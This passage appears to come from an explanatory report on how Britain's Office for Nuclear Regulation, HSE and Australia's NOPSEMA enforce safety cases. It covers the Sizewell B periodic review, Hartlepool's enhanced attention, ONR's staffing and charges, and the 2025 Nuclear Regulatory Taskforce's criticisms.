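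ONR and HSE can prosecute in England and Wales, while in Scotland the public prosecutor decides whether to prosecute. In 2024 a court fined Sellafield Ltd £332,500 after the company admitted cyber security offences, including a failure to follow its ONR-approved security plan. In an offshore case, a court fined Total £1.125 million over a gas leak at its Elgin platform that began in March 2012 and lasted more than seven weeks.

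The Sellafield fine equals about four hours of income for the reactor in the earlier calculation. A conviction can also damage a company's reputation, but for a large operator the power to stop or delay work is usually a much greater financial threat than a fine.

### Sizewell B's periodic safety review

Sizewell B, in Suffolk, began generating electricity in 1995. In January 2024 EDF submitted its third ten-yearly review of the safety case, which licence condition 15 requires, and concluded that the reactor could run safely until 2035. EDF found 42 matters of some significance for nuclear safety and 295 minor ones, but nothing it had to fix before ONR's decision.

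EDF's independent reviewers had examined the work, and its nuclear safety committee supported it. ONR then carried out 15 specialist assessments, which it summarised in ONR's *Assessment of the Third Periodic Safety Review (PSR3)* (2025). Twelve inspectors found the review adequate and three did not:

- **Fault studies.** EDF argued that the safety case written about 30 years earlier was still essentially fit for purpose, and that previous reviews had compared it with the standards of their day. The inspector saw too little evidence that EDF had compared it with modern standards.
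- **External hazards.** EDF had given only limited attention to climate change. The inspector wanted new estimates of coastal flooding, extreme rain and high air temperatures, and evidence that the plant could withstand them.
- **Internal hazards.** EDF had not properly reviewed dangers inside the plant. It had also failed to finish important work from the previous review, including two matters concerning floods from the pipes that supply essential cooling water.

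Even an inspector who found the review adequate could ask for substantial work. The structural integrity inspector, for example, told EDF to update its safety case for the casing of one reactor coolant pump. The casing had a repair dating from the start of its life, and EDF had limited plans for inspecting it.

ONR gave amber ratings to seven of the 15 assessments. It made 16 findings that required more work and concluded that EDF's arrangements under condition 15 were inadequate. ONR had already found some of the same shortfalls in EDF's reviews of its gas-cooled reactors, so the company had not applied the lessons at Sizewell B. EDF also had not been reviewing Sizewell B's safety case between the ten-yearly reviews, as it does for the gas-cooled reactors.

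ONR applied the enforcement management model and sent EDF an enforcement letter on 28 January 2025 (ONR, 2025). EDF had to redo its reports on fault analysis and hazards. ONR also planned an inspection by January 2028 to check whether EDF was resolving shortfalls on time.

ONR did not order a shutdown or serve an improvement notice. Its inspectors had found no immediate safety concern, and they trusted EDF to act if the new work revealed one. But ONR said it could not yet judge whether the reactor would be safe to run until 2035.

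These two positions are compatible, but the first is weaker than it sounds. The fault studies inspector had assessed EDF's review, not the safety case itself, and so had little chance of finding many faults in the plant. The external hazards inspector thought the implications for nuclear safety were unclear. ONR therefore had no evidence of an urgent danger, but in these areas it also lacked the up-to-date analysis needed to rule one out.

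There were good reasons not to close the station. Most of the engineering assessments were favourable, and a gap in a review does not mean the plant's defences have a gap. The delay in finishing the earlier work is harder to defend. ONR gave its decision on the second review in January 2015, and its guidance normally allows two years for improvements, but some improvements were still unfinished ten years later. EDF accepted that progress had been unsatisfactory but argued that the remaining risk was lower than in 2015 and needed no immediate response.

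Inspections have gone better since then, with ONR (2026) and ONR (2026) recording green ratings and no notices or enforcement letters in the first half of 2026. But in his annual report that October, chief nuclear inspector Mike Finnerty still listed the periodic review among matters needing stronger delivery, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026).

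The government and EDF have agreed terms for running Sizewell B until 2055 (World Nuclear News, *Sizewell B lifetime extension terms agreed to 2055*, 2026). ONR has no formal say in how long a station operates, but it can stop the reactor if EDF fails to keep the safety case adequate.

### Hartlepool's move to significantly enhanced attention

ONR can also increase its attention to an entire site. BBC's *What is happening at Hartlepool Power Station?* describes three levels of attention, from Level 3 (lowest risk) to Level 1 (highest). ONR calls Level 2 "enhanced" and Level 1 "significantly enhanced". The level has no legal force, but it determines how much time inspectors spend on a site and shows the public that ONR is worried about the site's performance.

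ONR moved Hartlepool, one of EDF's older gas-cooled stations, to Level 2 in April 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International, ONR's reasons included workplace safety, the number of incidents and the production of nuclear safety cases. EDF had already submitted an improvement plan. Superintending inspector Mike Webb said in ONR's *Nuclear site moved into enhanced regulatory attention* (2025) that he was confident the plan would address the concerns.

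It did not do so quickly enough. In *Thirty six incidents reported at Hartlepool nuclear power plant since 2025*, Pashby (2026) counted the incidents that EDF reported to ONR between January 2025 and May 2026. EDF or ONR rated 35 of the 36 as having no safety significance. That rating apparently covers only nuclear safety, because Finnerty's annual report describes events in which workers were hurt or could have been. In August 2025, Pashby's magazine, *New Civil Engineer*, reported an improvement notice over a steam release that had damaged a worker's hearing.

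In March 2026 ONR moved the station to Level 1. By then ONR was also dissatisfied with how EDF was delivering the improvements it had promised (ONR, *Nuclear site moved into significantly-enhanced regulatory attention*, 2026). ONR no longer listed safety cases among its main reasons for the move.

ONR (2026) reports that it then summoned Hartlepool's senior managers to a "holding to account" meeting and assigned a second experienced site inspector. The inspectors observed meetings and how managers made decisions. They rated the station's emergency arrangements amber and had yet to decide on enforcement action. ONR issued no notices, enforcement letters or shutdown directions at Hartlepool between January and March, and considered the station safe to operate.

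The regulator also suspended planned formal safety inspections until July so that EDF could concentrate on improving the station and returning it to service. Specialists who inspected the seawater cooling systems gave no rating, for the same reason.

Holding fewer formal inspections was a sensible way to avoid overloading a struggling station, and inspectors were there more often than before. But a formal inspection gives ONR a planned sample and a published rating. Outsiders have the most reason to ask whether a station is improving when it is struggling, and fewer formal inspections leave them with less evidence.

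### Chevron's corroded stairs and the right to appeal

If HSE refuses to accept the safety case for a new offshore installation, the installation is not allowed to operate. If HSE refuses a major change, the operator can carry on under its current safety case, as in Australia.

Once an installation is operating, inspectors can serve notices when equipment no longer matches what the safety case assumes. In April 2013 HSE inspectors visited Chevron's Captain platform in the North Sea. They concluded that corrosion had made the stairs and metal gratings leading to the helicopter deck unsafe, and an inspector served a prohibition notice. Helicopters are usually one of the main ways to evacuate a platform, so those stairs also matter in an emergency.

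A company has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal against a notice. An appeal suspends an improvement notice until the tribunal decides. A prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal lifts it, because people could be hurt in the meantime.

Chevron appealed and had the metalwork tested. It passed the British Standard strength test, and the tribunal cancelled the notice. HSE argued that the tribunal should have considered only what the inspector knew, or could reasonably have found out, at the time. In 2018 the Supreme Court held instead that a tribunal must decide whether the danger existed when the inspector served the notice, and may use evidence that became available later.

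An inspector can therefore make a reasonable judgement and still lose an appeal. A refusal to grant permission is harder to overturn. As a last resort, the company can ask a court for judicial review, but the judge mainly considers whether the regulator acted lawfully and reasonably, and does not reassess the engineering.

The difference makes sense because a company asking for permission has to prove that its plans are safe, and any remaining doubt counts against it. When an inspector stops work already under way, the company can bring new evidence that the work was safe. The difference also gives regulators a reason to settle doubts before they give permission, since a later order to stop has to survive a closer examination of the facts.

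### Why the strongest powers are rare

ONR's published record suggests that it seldom uses its strongest powers over nuclear safety cases. Its Sizewell B reports for the first quarter of 2025 and the first half of 2026 list two enforcement letters and no notices. One letter was about the periodic review and the other about a contractor's injured foot. Nine months at one station cannot give a national rate, but the reports list no notice even for the periodic review, which three specialists judged inadequate.

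ONR serves notices more readily over ordinary workplace dangers. Besides those over asbestos at Torness and steam at Hartlepool, it served fire safety notices on five contractors at Hinkley Point C, as described in Nuclear Engineering International's *Hinkley faces fire safety action*. Notices suit these problems because an inspector can point to a specific breach and the company can usually correct it by a fixed date. It is much harder to specify when EDF has analysed every possible accident at Sizewell B carefully enough.

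Companies also often stop before ONR orders them to. EDF kept Reactor 3 at Hunterston B shut for 29 months, knowing that it could not restart the reactor until ONR was satisfied, and a count of shutdown directions would miss this. Nor does any enforcement action appear on the record when a company waits at a hold point. In such cases, ONR's powers may be working well without ONR having to use them.

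Settling matters informally can also let them drag on. EDF left some flood protection work at Sizewell B unfinished for years after ONR expected it. At Hartlepool, ONR trusted an improvement plan and had to step in more forcefully 11 months later. Stronger action might not have worked faster, since an operator served with a notice still has to find experienced staff and finish difficult analyses. But a legal deadline for the flood work would have made it harder for EDF to keep putting it off.

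Critics also worry that ONR is too close to the companies it regulates. On 12 November 2026 ONR published a letter to the chancellor that Finnerty had signed on behalf of a new forum of nuclear chief executives. A former chief inspector objected that a regulator cannot have "a shared purpose" with its industry (Pashby, 2026, *Former nuclear chief inspector ‘uncomfortable’ with letter sent to chancellor from regulator*). The letter makes ONR's restraint harder for outsiders to trust, though it does not show that ONR was lenient on any particular safety case.

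To judge whether that restraint is justified, it would be more useful to know how long serious shortfalls stay open, and whether ONR takes stronger action when a company misses a deadline, than how many notices it issues. By that standard, ONR waited too long over the flood work at Sizewell B.

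## Staff, fees and independence at the three regulators

ONR needs staff who understand both floods and reactors to press EDF to finish overdue flood work. It recruits them from the same small pool of engineers as EDF, and fees charged to the nuclear industry cover most of their wages. HSE and NOPSEMA also charge the companies they regulate.

### What in-house assessment costs

ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) gives these figures for years ending in March:

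| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the end of the year | 699 | 679 |
| Average staff (full-time equivalent) | 668 | 658 |
| Total spending | £105.6 million | £105.7 million |
| Staff costs | £74.0 million | £76.5 million |
| Technical support from outside | £2.3 million | £3.6 million |
| Income from the nuclear industry | £98.6 million | £98.5 million |
| Industry's share of all income | 95% | 93% |
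| Median pay | £83,713 | £87,184 |
| Staff turnover | 6.7% | 6.1% |

The staff figures include people who run ONR's finances, computers and offices as well as inspectors. ONR also regulates security, transport and the accounting of nuclear material, so only part of its spending goes on assessing safety cases. In 2025/26 it spent £58.0 million on regulating licensed sites and £18.1 million on Generic Design Assessment.

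The £58.0 million averages roughly £1.6 million for each of about three dozen sites, though a complex site like Sellafield must take far more than a single power station. ONR assessed three reactor designs during the year, at an average of about £6 million each. Assessing the Rolls-Royce SMR probably cost more than assessing the other two because it was in the detailed third step.

The three regulators oversee very different things:

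| | ONR | HSE (offshore) | NOPSEMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it oversees | About three dozen licensed sites (2026) | 320 installations that moved to the 2015 rules | About 145 facilities, including 91 pipelines (2024) |
| How companies pay | Charges that recover ONR's costs | Charges for inspectors' time | Levies |
| Sponsoring department | Energy (since August 2026) | Work and Pensions | Industry, Science and Resources |

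The number of sites is a poor measure of the work involved, since a pipeline can fail in far fewer ways than a reactor. The total staff of HSE or NOPSEMA is also a poor basis for comparison, because both do a lot besides assessing offshore safety cases. NOPSEMA also carries out the functions of the Offshore Infrastructure Regulator, which covers offshore wind farms, according to its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). Its *Annual Data Tables* (2026) list 477 submissions for assessment in 2025, and fewer than a quarter were safety cases.

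### Finding and training inspectors

ONR mostly looks for people who already know their subject. In *Help shape the safe future of the UK’s nuclear industry*, an advertisement for human factors inspectors, it asks for experienced professionals, who will have to distil large amounts of information, make judgements based on evidence and write clear, concise reports. A good engineer may never have had to write such a report for a reader who could end up in court.

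British inspectors also need legal authority. ONR and HSE appoint each inspector in writing, and the appointment specifies which powers that person may use, such as entering a site or serving a notice. An outside expert on graphite has none of these powers without an appointment, even if they know more about the subject than anyone at ONR.

ONR runs its own training academy. In 2025/26 its staff took 277 different courses, and 95% of staff attended at least one taught by an instructor. Of those who attended, 89% agreed that the courses developed skills for the job. These figures don't measure whether an inspector can spot a weak argument. ONR introduced a new process for checking technical competence, but it did not finish a planned analysis of what training the whole organisation needs.

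It also trains apprentices through a degree in nuclear engineering. They will need years of experience before they can replace a senior specialist.

### Can ONR replace the specialists it loses?

ONR's turnover of 6.1% means about 40 people leave each year, mainly through retirement and resignation. ONR reports that these departures caused no concern about capacity. It was reducing its workforce and did so faster than planned.

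An average can hide trouble in a small team. Suppose four inspectors cover one specialism, and each has a 6.1% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that at least one leaves within three years is

1 − 0.939¹² = 53%.

The team is then a quarter below strength for two years if ONR needs that long to recruit and train a successor. The effect is worse if several inspectors of about the same age retire together.

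The government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce reviewed British nuclear regulation in 2025. Its interim findings suggested a temporary boost to ONR's capacity to soften a "cliff-edge drop in capability due to retirement". Its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, estimated that the whole sector would have to recruit and train about 40,000 people in five years. The taskforce expected critical shortages of nuclear engineers and safety case experts, whom ONR also needs.

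The taskforce also thought that several regulators paid too little to attract and keep talented staff. The UK government accepted this. Its *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) says that pay for specialised regulatory roles has not kept up with the skill they require, and promises to improve pay if the regulators also change their culture.

ONR's pay is high for the public sector. A quarter of its staff earn more than about £108,000, and it has special schemes to retain people with rare skills. Low turnover suggests that most inspectors do not leave for better-paid jobs in industry. But turnover doesn't measure how many good engineers never apply, and an average for all staff could hide higher turnover in the few specialisms where companies compete hardest.

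When specialists leave, ONR can also lose what they know about a plant. It lists this among its strategic risks, and has found that it has no central store of knowledge and no consistent way of passing it on. Dallas's advice to keep a full written record of each assessment helps, but a new inspector may not learn from a report on one safety case which of the licensee's earlier promises proved unreliable.

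### Advice from contractors

ONR hires technical support contractors for subjects its own staff cannot fully cover, or when it needs an independent calculation. At Hunterston B, for example, statisticians and university researchers advised ONR's graphite inspector on EDF's forecasts. ONR's inspectors still make the regulatory judgement and answer for it.

In 2025/26 ONR spent about £21 on its own staff for every £1 on technical support. It had budgeted £8.0 million for this support but spent £3.6 million. ONR says it spent less because some programmes ran to a different timetable, it needed less advice than expected, and its own staff did some of the work.

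A regulator could save on permanent staff by hiring more contractors, but it would still need people who could tell good advice from bad. ONR expects the same of licensees, who must understand what their consultants write. An inspector who only passed on a contractor's conclusion could not explain it if EDF's engineers objected.

Contractors may also have conflicts of interest. If a consultancy helped EDF forecast how cracks will spread and then checked the forecast for ONR, it would be reviewing its own work. Even a consultancy that had no part in the forecast might hesitate to criticise a company that could give it larger contracts next year.

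The first problem is fairly simple to fix because a contract can bar advisers from checking their own work, as the law does for offshore verifiers. The second is harder because nearly every expert in a subject as narrow as reactor graphite has worked with the one company that runs the reactors. A regulator may have to accept some of these links, make advisers disclose them, and ask a second group to check the most important results.

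### Charging the companies

Industry provided 93% of ONR's income in 2025/26. Most of the rest came from government, including a grant for work that ONR cannot legally charge for, such as fire safety.

Although companies pay the people who judge them, EDF cannot choose a different nuclear regulator the way a shipowner can often choose another classification society. ONR also makes no profit from its charges. In 2025/26 it collected £58.004 million for regulating licensed sites, which cost £58.008 million.

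Delay costs a large company much more than ONR's charges do, so the company has far more reason to press for a quick decision than for a smaller bill. If ONR held up the 1,200-megawatt reactor from the earlier example for a week, the company would lose about £14 million in income, several times the average yearly cost of regulating a site.

A regulator that charges licensees for its costs could do more work than necessary, since the licensee pays for each extra question. This is one reason companies want to know the price in advance.

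NOPSEMA instead charges Australian operators a safety case levy for each facility. Regulations fix the amount, so it does not rise with the hours an assessor spends on the case. NOPSEMA's *2024–25 Cost Effectiveness Report* explains the underlying policy that those who receive a government service should normally pay what it costs.

NOPSEMA has to publish how it calculates the cost of each levy and review the calculation regularly. The finance department assesses the risks of the charges and a minister approves them, according to the Australian Government (2022). The government raised several levies that year, including the one for safety cases. Energy News Bulletin's *NOPSEMA puts up its prices for regulatory services* reported a rise of 13%, well above inflation.

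### The planned change to ONR's charges

The British government wants ONR's charges to be more predictable and to reflect more closely the difficulty of each case and the expertise it requires from inspectors. It also intends to let ONR keep surpluses, within limits, to invest in its own skills. At present ONR relies on government loans for working capital and some investment.

A reserve would help ONR recruit before a wave of applications arrives. If it expected four new reactor designs in two years, it could start training inspectors now without waiting for a designer to pay for them. But the limits on the reserve matter, because a regulator that can keep surpluses has a reason to overcharge.

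Fixed prices would make charges predictable but could create a different problem. Suppose ONR agrees to assess a design for £6 million, but the safety case is so poor that a proper assessment costs £8 million. If ONR can recover its costs, the designer pays the extra £2 million and has a reason to submit better work next time. With a fixed price, ONR has to find the money elsewhere or cut the assessment short. ONR could avoid this by giving an estimate and keeping the right to charge more for a poor submission, though the designer would have less certainty.

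ONR has not settled on a new charging system. Its *Corporate Plan 2026/27* (2026), which sets a budget of £110.8 million, commits it only to developing options this year for a phased change. The government would have to amend several pieces of legislation, and aims to do so by the end of 2027 if parliament has time. Meanwhile, ONR plans to make its existing charges clearer.

### Moving between regulator and industry

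An inspector who once ran a reactor knows where operators cut corners, but may also sympathise with former colleagues or hope to work with them again. In some specialisms, the licensee is almost the only other employer.

The government wants more movement of this kind and plans to expand a secondment programme for the nuclear sector from 20 placements a year in 2026/27 to 160 by 2029/30. It also plans to create new routes for staff to move between companies, government and regulators. This could ease ONR's shortage of specialists, and engineers who have spent a year at ONR might write better safety cases afterwards.

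It would also increase the number of people at ONR who expect to return to a licensee. ONR could bar them from assessing their employer's safety cases, but then an engineer on loan from EDF could not work on most of Britain's operating reactors, which may be the subject they know best.

ONR's board members must declare their interests at each meeting. In 2025/26 they declared five conflicts, all about executives' own pay or performance. That is reassuring about the board, but specialists well below board level write the assessments, and their past and future employers matter at least as much as board members' interests.

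### Which department is in charge?

A sponsoring department oversees a regulator's governance and finances and answers for it in parliament. Until this year, ONR's sponsor was the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which is not responsible for energy policy.

This was deliberate. BEIS's *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2022), a review published by the former business and energy department, explained that the arrangement kept ONR's management separate from the ministers responsible for nuclear policy, and said this was particularly important because the government was promoting nuclear power. ONR believed strongly that the structure was fundamental to its independence. The review allowed for another arrangement if it proved clearly more efficient and ONR could stay independent in a different way.

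Sponsorship of ONR moved to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero on 1 August 2026, following an announcement in July (ONR (2026)). The department wants to see new reactors built, which ONR has the power to stop.

Lord Cullen objected to a similar overlap after Piper Alpha, but the present one is less serious. ONR is a separate public corporation with its own board, and ministers do not make its regulatory decisions. The government says only the sponsorship work has moved.

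The energy department does not gain much power over ONR's income either, because the sponsor's grant is less than 5% of the budget. Ministers have more influence through appointments, because they approve the choice of ONR's chief executive and chief nuclear inspector, at present the same person, and agree that person's pay. A minister frustrated by slow decisions could look for someone more accommodating without interfering in a particular case.

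Australia's NOPSEMA is in the portfolio of the department that handles offshore petroleum policy, so Britain has moved closer to the Australian arrangement, although HSE's offshore inspectors remain under DWP.

### Is there evidence of capture?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to control. The 2022 review found no sign of it at ONR. The reviewers interviewed more than 40 people outside ONR and concluded that ONR had a good record of making sure the industry operated safely. They also cited a 2019 International Atomic Energy Agency mission, in which foreign experts compared British regulation with international standards and judged ONR's independence favourably.

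Both findings are some evidence in ONR's favour, but neither team re-examined a large sample of safety cases to see whether ONR should have refused them. Both teams also assessed ONR while DWP was its sponsor, so their approval does not extend to the new arrangement.

More recent critics mostly accuse ONR of excessive caution. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce described an independent study of ONR's culture, which found that staff did not always follow the organisation's official values, such as open-mindedness, and that in practice they also valued avoiding risk and protecting ONR's reputation. A captured regulator is unlikely to be known for excessive caution, but the companies that pay for caution have an interest in calling it excessive.

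ONR also acts on some complaints from insiders. Of the 19 whistleblowing cases it closed in 2025/26, two led to enforcement action, one led to an investigation that ended in a prosecution, and 13 needed no regulatory action.

The government's internal auditors gave ONR only "limited" assurance on its governance, risk management and internal controls, partly because of changes among its leaders and gaps in capability. ONR's own assurance team found nothing significant that undermined confidence in its regulatory decisions.

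The stronger pressure on ONR now comes from government. Ministers have asked nuclear companies and regulators to find ways to "increase risk appetite within the law", and ONR has promised to become less risk-averse. That change may be right where inspectors have demanded expensive work for little benefit. But an inspector who wants to refuse a weak safety case now has to do so in an organisation that has publicly committed to helping the industry grow.

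## The 2025 review of British nuclear regulation

Much of the pressure on ONR to become less cautious comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a review that the prime minister commissioned in early 2025. The economist John Fingleton led the taskforce, which examined safety, environmental and planning rules for civil and defence projects and reported that November. It concluded that Britain had become the most expensive country in the world for nuclear construction, and that regulation was central to the problem.

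The taskforce praised Britain's nuclear safety record and said it did not want to weaken safety. It objected that companies and regulators spend a lot of time and money on tiny reductions in risk. Delay can also do harm. One reactor at Hinkley Point C should produce about 12 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and generating the same amount from gas would release about 4.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. An inspector deciding whether to ask for more analysis cannot take those emissions into account.

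### Safety cases written for the regulator

The taskforce found that companies often write a safety case to get the regulator's approval, when it should help the people who run the plant. A company that fears difficult questions adds more analysis, which takes inspectors longer to read and gives them more to question. Some companies and regulators then hire consultants to write or assess the documents, and the consultants have little reason to keep them short. The people who need the safety case may then be unable to find the important parts.

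This could make a plant less safe as well as more expensive. The taskforce pointed out that Charles Haddon-Cave had criticised overcomplicated safety cases after the loss of the Nimrod, and that the nuclear sector had not learned the lesson.

The complaint about outsourcing applies less to ONR, which spends about £21 on its own staff for every £1 on outside technical support. The taskforce was more worried about the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, a team inside the Ministry of Defence that relies heavily on contractors.

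In defence, the taskforce wants the team that produces a safety case to do most of the technical review, and later reviewers to focus more on whether people followed the right process. This would avoid several groups redoing the same calculation, but it could also repeat the weakness that Haddon-Cave found in audits that checked only process.

### How guidance hardens into rules

ONR's principles and technical guides are meant to help inspectors judge a case. According to the taskforce, companies often treat them as a list of requirements, and inspectors can apply relevant good practice too rigidly. Some people in the industry mistakenly call it "regulatory good practice".

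Standards can then rise without anyone finding a new danger, an effect the taskforce calls a ratchet. Suppose most reactors have two emergency pumps, but one designer adds a third because there happens to be room. ONR accepts the design. An inspector asks the next designer why its reactor has only two, and the designer adds a pump to avoid an argument. A third designer now has two precedents to argue against, although nobody has shown that two pumps were unsafe.

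The review's clearest example of rigid benchmarking is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE put through Generic Design Assessment. The design had its spent fuel pool high in the building, as is normal for this type of reactor. Some ONR inspectors objected because Sizewell B, a different type, limits crane lifts of fuel to 30 centimetres. The alternatives they discussed included a ramp that would have needed a structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, but only after Hitachi-GE had spent considerable time and money.

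### The ratchet in radiation targets

The best evidence for a ratchet is in ONR's own dose benchmarks. In 2006 the regulator lowered some of the doses below which inspectors normally stop asking for improvements, because average doses in the industry had fallen. It acknowledged that estimates of the risk from radiation had not changed much. Companies that had reduced their doses therefore helped make the benchmarks stricter.

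For people outside a nuclear site, the level is 0.02 millisieverts a year. The taskforce explains that it comes from two assumptions. A yearly risk of death of 1 in a million is low enough to be broadly acceptable, and each sievert of radiation adds 5% to a person's chance of dying from cancer. The dose that produces the acceptable risk is therefore

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts.

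A passenger on a transatlantic flight receives about four times as much radiation. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures.

Defenders of the level reply that inspectors use it only to decide when to stop, and that nobody has to reach it. The taskforce answers that ONR called it an "objective" and said that such levels reflect modern standards, so designers naturally aimed for it. ONR's plan to rename it suggests that the criticism had some merit.

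The taskforce's international comparison is weaker. It notes that radiation experts recommend a planning limit of no more than 0.3 millisieverts a year for the public from a single source. ONR's figure should be lower than that, because it marks the dose below which inspectors stop pursuing the matter, whereas the experts' limit is the maximum that designers should plan for.

The remaining dispute is about how dangerous small doses are. The 5% figure relies on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Even the international commission that recommends this model acknowledges uncertainty at low doses, but the UK government has decided to keep it. Under the model, ONR's proposed new level of 0.1 millisieverts corresponds to a risk of 5 in a million. That may still be a sensible level at which to stop, but it means accepting a higher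 estimated risk.

### Why companies seldom challenge an inspector

Suppose an inspector suggests a £5 million filter that the company thinks is useless. Arguing about it would delay a large reactor by a month and cost £60 million in lost income, so the company buys the filter. The inspector may never learn that the company disagreed.

The company may also be able to pass on the cost. Many nuclear contracts reimburse the contractor's expenses and add a profit, and much of the industry faces little competition. The taskforce therefore blames both regulators and weak commercial incentives for "gold-plating", which means adding more protection than the risk justifies.

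During the assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, for example, the design gained extra air filters that reduced the dose by a ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If that means the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, the annual reduction per person is about the dose a passenger receives in half a minute of a transatlantic flight. The taskforce calls the change expensive but doesn't give a price or say whether an inspector asked for the filters or the designer offered them.

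Sometimes companies assume, without asking, that the regulator will object. One told the taskforce that it had avoided modular manufacturing, which could have saved a lot of time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would disapprove, though the regulator said nobody had asked.

Companies that do argue with their regulators can succeed. The Atomic Weapons Establishment persuaded its regulators to accept less demanding earthquake protection for a new building, which saved about £94 million and nine months. This supports the claim that the usual approach can be wasteful, but it also shows that regulators will listen to a well-prepared company.

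The taskforce wrongly stated that companies cannot appeal against improvement or prohibition notices under the Health and Safety at Work Act. Chevron won such an appeal over the stairs on its Captain platform. Few of the disputes that worry the taskforce involve notices, but the error matters in a report about why companies do not challenge regulators.

### Which costs come from ONR?

The taskforce blames the whole system and does not single out ONR. Of its 47 recommendations, 27 appear in its chapters on environmental assessment and planning. Its worked examples also have several different causes:

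| Example | Cost or saving | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Backup safety system at Hinkley Point C | Hundreds of millions of pounds | British expectations for reactor control systems |
| Fish protection at Hinkley Point C | £700 million | Conditions of planning consent |
| Earthquake protection at the Atomic Weapons Establishment | £94 million saved | Safety standards, which the company challenged |
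| Asbestos removal at Winfrith | £8.5 million and a 12-month delay | A change of regulator and a second asbestos licence |
| Fuel pool in the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor | No figure | ONR inspectors' use of a benchmark from Sizewell B |

The fish protection measures have the highest stated cost, and they are unrelated to nuclear safety. EDF's modelling suggests that they would save 0.083 salmon a year, or one every 12 years, though they would save more of some other species. At Winfrith, a closed reactor site, the company running the site had to get an asbestos licence after the change of regulator, even though its contractor already had one. The second licence did not change how anyone did the work.

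Outsiders cannot easily check these examples. The taskforce did not directly cite the consultation responses or the evidence behind its case studies, partly because it wanted people to speak openly. That probably produced franker answers, but readers cannot see who supplied an estimate or whether the regulator disputed it. A few striking cases cannot show how often inspectors demand too much. To measure that, somebody would have to take a broad sample of ONR's decisions and compare the cost of each with the risk it removed.

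Nuclear projects have also gone badly under other regulators. The taskforce mentions huge overruns at Olkiluoto in Finland, Flamanville in France and Vogtle in the United States. It attributes them to technical complexity, divided responsibility and rigid processes, among other things. The UK government adds that Britain lost skilled workers in the 22 years between Sizewell B starting up and construction beginning at Hinkley Point C. The taskforce is probably right that regulation raises costs, but its evidence does not show how much of the total cost comes from ONR.

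### The extra safety system at Hinkley Point C

EDF based Hinkley Point C on Flamanville 3, which has two computer-based protection systems. The taskforce says the two systems differ enough from each other to satisfy French rules. To meet British expectations, EDF had to add a third system that does not use computers.

The new system needed 76 more equipment cabinets for each reactor, and EDF doubled the size of the control panels in the main control room. Britain also put the air conditioning that cools the control equipment in a higher safety class. The buildings that house the extra cooling equipment needed two more floors. Designing the backup took more than a decade. The taskforce estimates that the additional equipment and larger buildings added hundreds of millions of pounds to the project's cost, but it does not give a separate figure for the backup.

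HSE objected in 2009 because it feared that the two computer systems could fail together, and the French regulator shared some of its concerns about the design. The taskforce's account leaves out that Sizewell B and the EPR at Olkiluoto already had backups without software, so the requirement was not uniquely British.

EDF and its partner Areva agreed to add the backup while HSE was still assessing the design. They may have accepted the safety argument, or they may have given in because arguing would take too long, as the taskforce complains that companies do.

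A rough calculation shows why reasonable engineers could disagree. Suppose the backup costs £300 million for two reactors, each reactor runs for 60 years, and a severe accident would cost £100 billion. Each reactor needs its protection system once a year, and a severe accident follows if both computers fail. If they fail together on 1 occasion in 100,000, and the backup would prevent every resulting accident, its benefit is

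2 × 60 × £100 billion ÷ 100,000 = £120 million.

The backup costs 2.5 times its benefit, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but EDF would have to install it if the disproportion factor were 3 or more. The benefit would be only £12,000 if both computers failed on 1 occasion in a billion, as the designers originally estimated. The decision depends mainly on how far one trusts the computers, and HSE had good reasons not to trust the original figures.

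### Is ONR too cautious?

Several of ONR's decisions do not fit the view that it is too cautious. It let NNB GenCo pour the concrete for a reactor building before engineers had confirmed some of the design assumptions, and it waited years for overdue flood work at Sizewell B. Its 14-month assessment of Reactor 3 at Hunterston B was slow, but during it EDF found a mistake in its own earthquake calculations.

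A regulator can be too demanding about small risks while being too patient about larger ones. An inspector can easily ask a designer for another filter, but getting an operator to finish a difficult flood analysis may take years. If ONR has this problem, it should shift its attention to the larger risks, because a general instruction to accept more risk would not solve it.

The taskforce wants ONR and the Environment Agency to appoint an internal challenger for important projects, someone from outside the team who would question decisions that seem too conservative. This is an easy way to catch a mistake like the one about the fuel pool. But the taskforce did not ask the challenger to question decisions that seem too lenient, which can be just as wrong.

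Critics outside the industry, such as the anti-nuclear campaigner Pete Roche, fear that pressure on ONR will weaken protection. The taskforce replies that simpler rules let people concentrate on the dangers that matter. Neither side can settle the question quickly, because a cheaper design saves money during construction, while a small increase in the chance of a rare accident might not show up for decades.

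ONR has mostly chosen to cooperate. In an article for Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), it summarised the finding that the system had become more process-heavy than the risks warranted, and said it planned to modernise its processes and give staff more power to make timely decisions.

### What the government accepted

The chancellor accepted all 47 recommendations in principle in November 2025. The UK government published its plan in March 2026 and promised to finish by the end of 2027 if parliament has time for the necessary laws. On several important points, the plan is milder than what the taskforce proposed:

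| Subject | Taskforce's proposal | Government's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Gross disproportion | Replace the test with one of proportionality | Define "grossly disproportionate" in law |
| Very low risks | Normally treat them as already ALARP | Ask an expert panel to clarify what regulators should expect |
| Nuclear Commission | Give final approval on all major regulatory decisions | Settle issues on which regulators cannot agree |

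The change to gross disproportion could affect many decisions. The taskforce argued that the courts have been inconsistent, and cited a Supreme Court judge, Lord Mance, who called the phrase "an unjustified gloss" on the law. The present test requires a factory to fit a £100,000 relief valve that brings a benefit of £50,000, but a test of simple proportionality might allow it to refuse. The effect of the government's version will depend on the definition it chooses.

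The government also plans to give ONR a legal objective to further Britain's goals for economic growth, climate and national security. ONR could then consider the emissions caused by delaying a reactor, which would address one of the taskforce's main complaints. The government insists that its plan is not deregulation. But inspectors will need to know whether safety or the new objective comes first when a safety measure is worth its cost but would delay a power station that ministers want.

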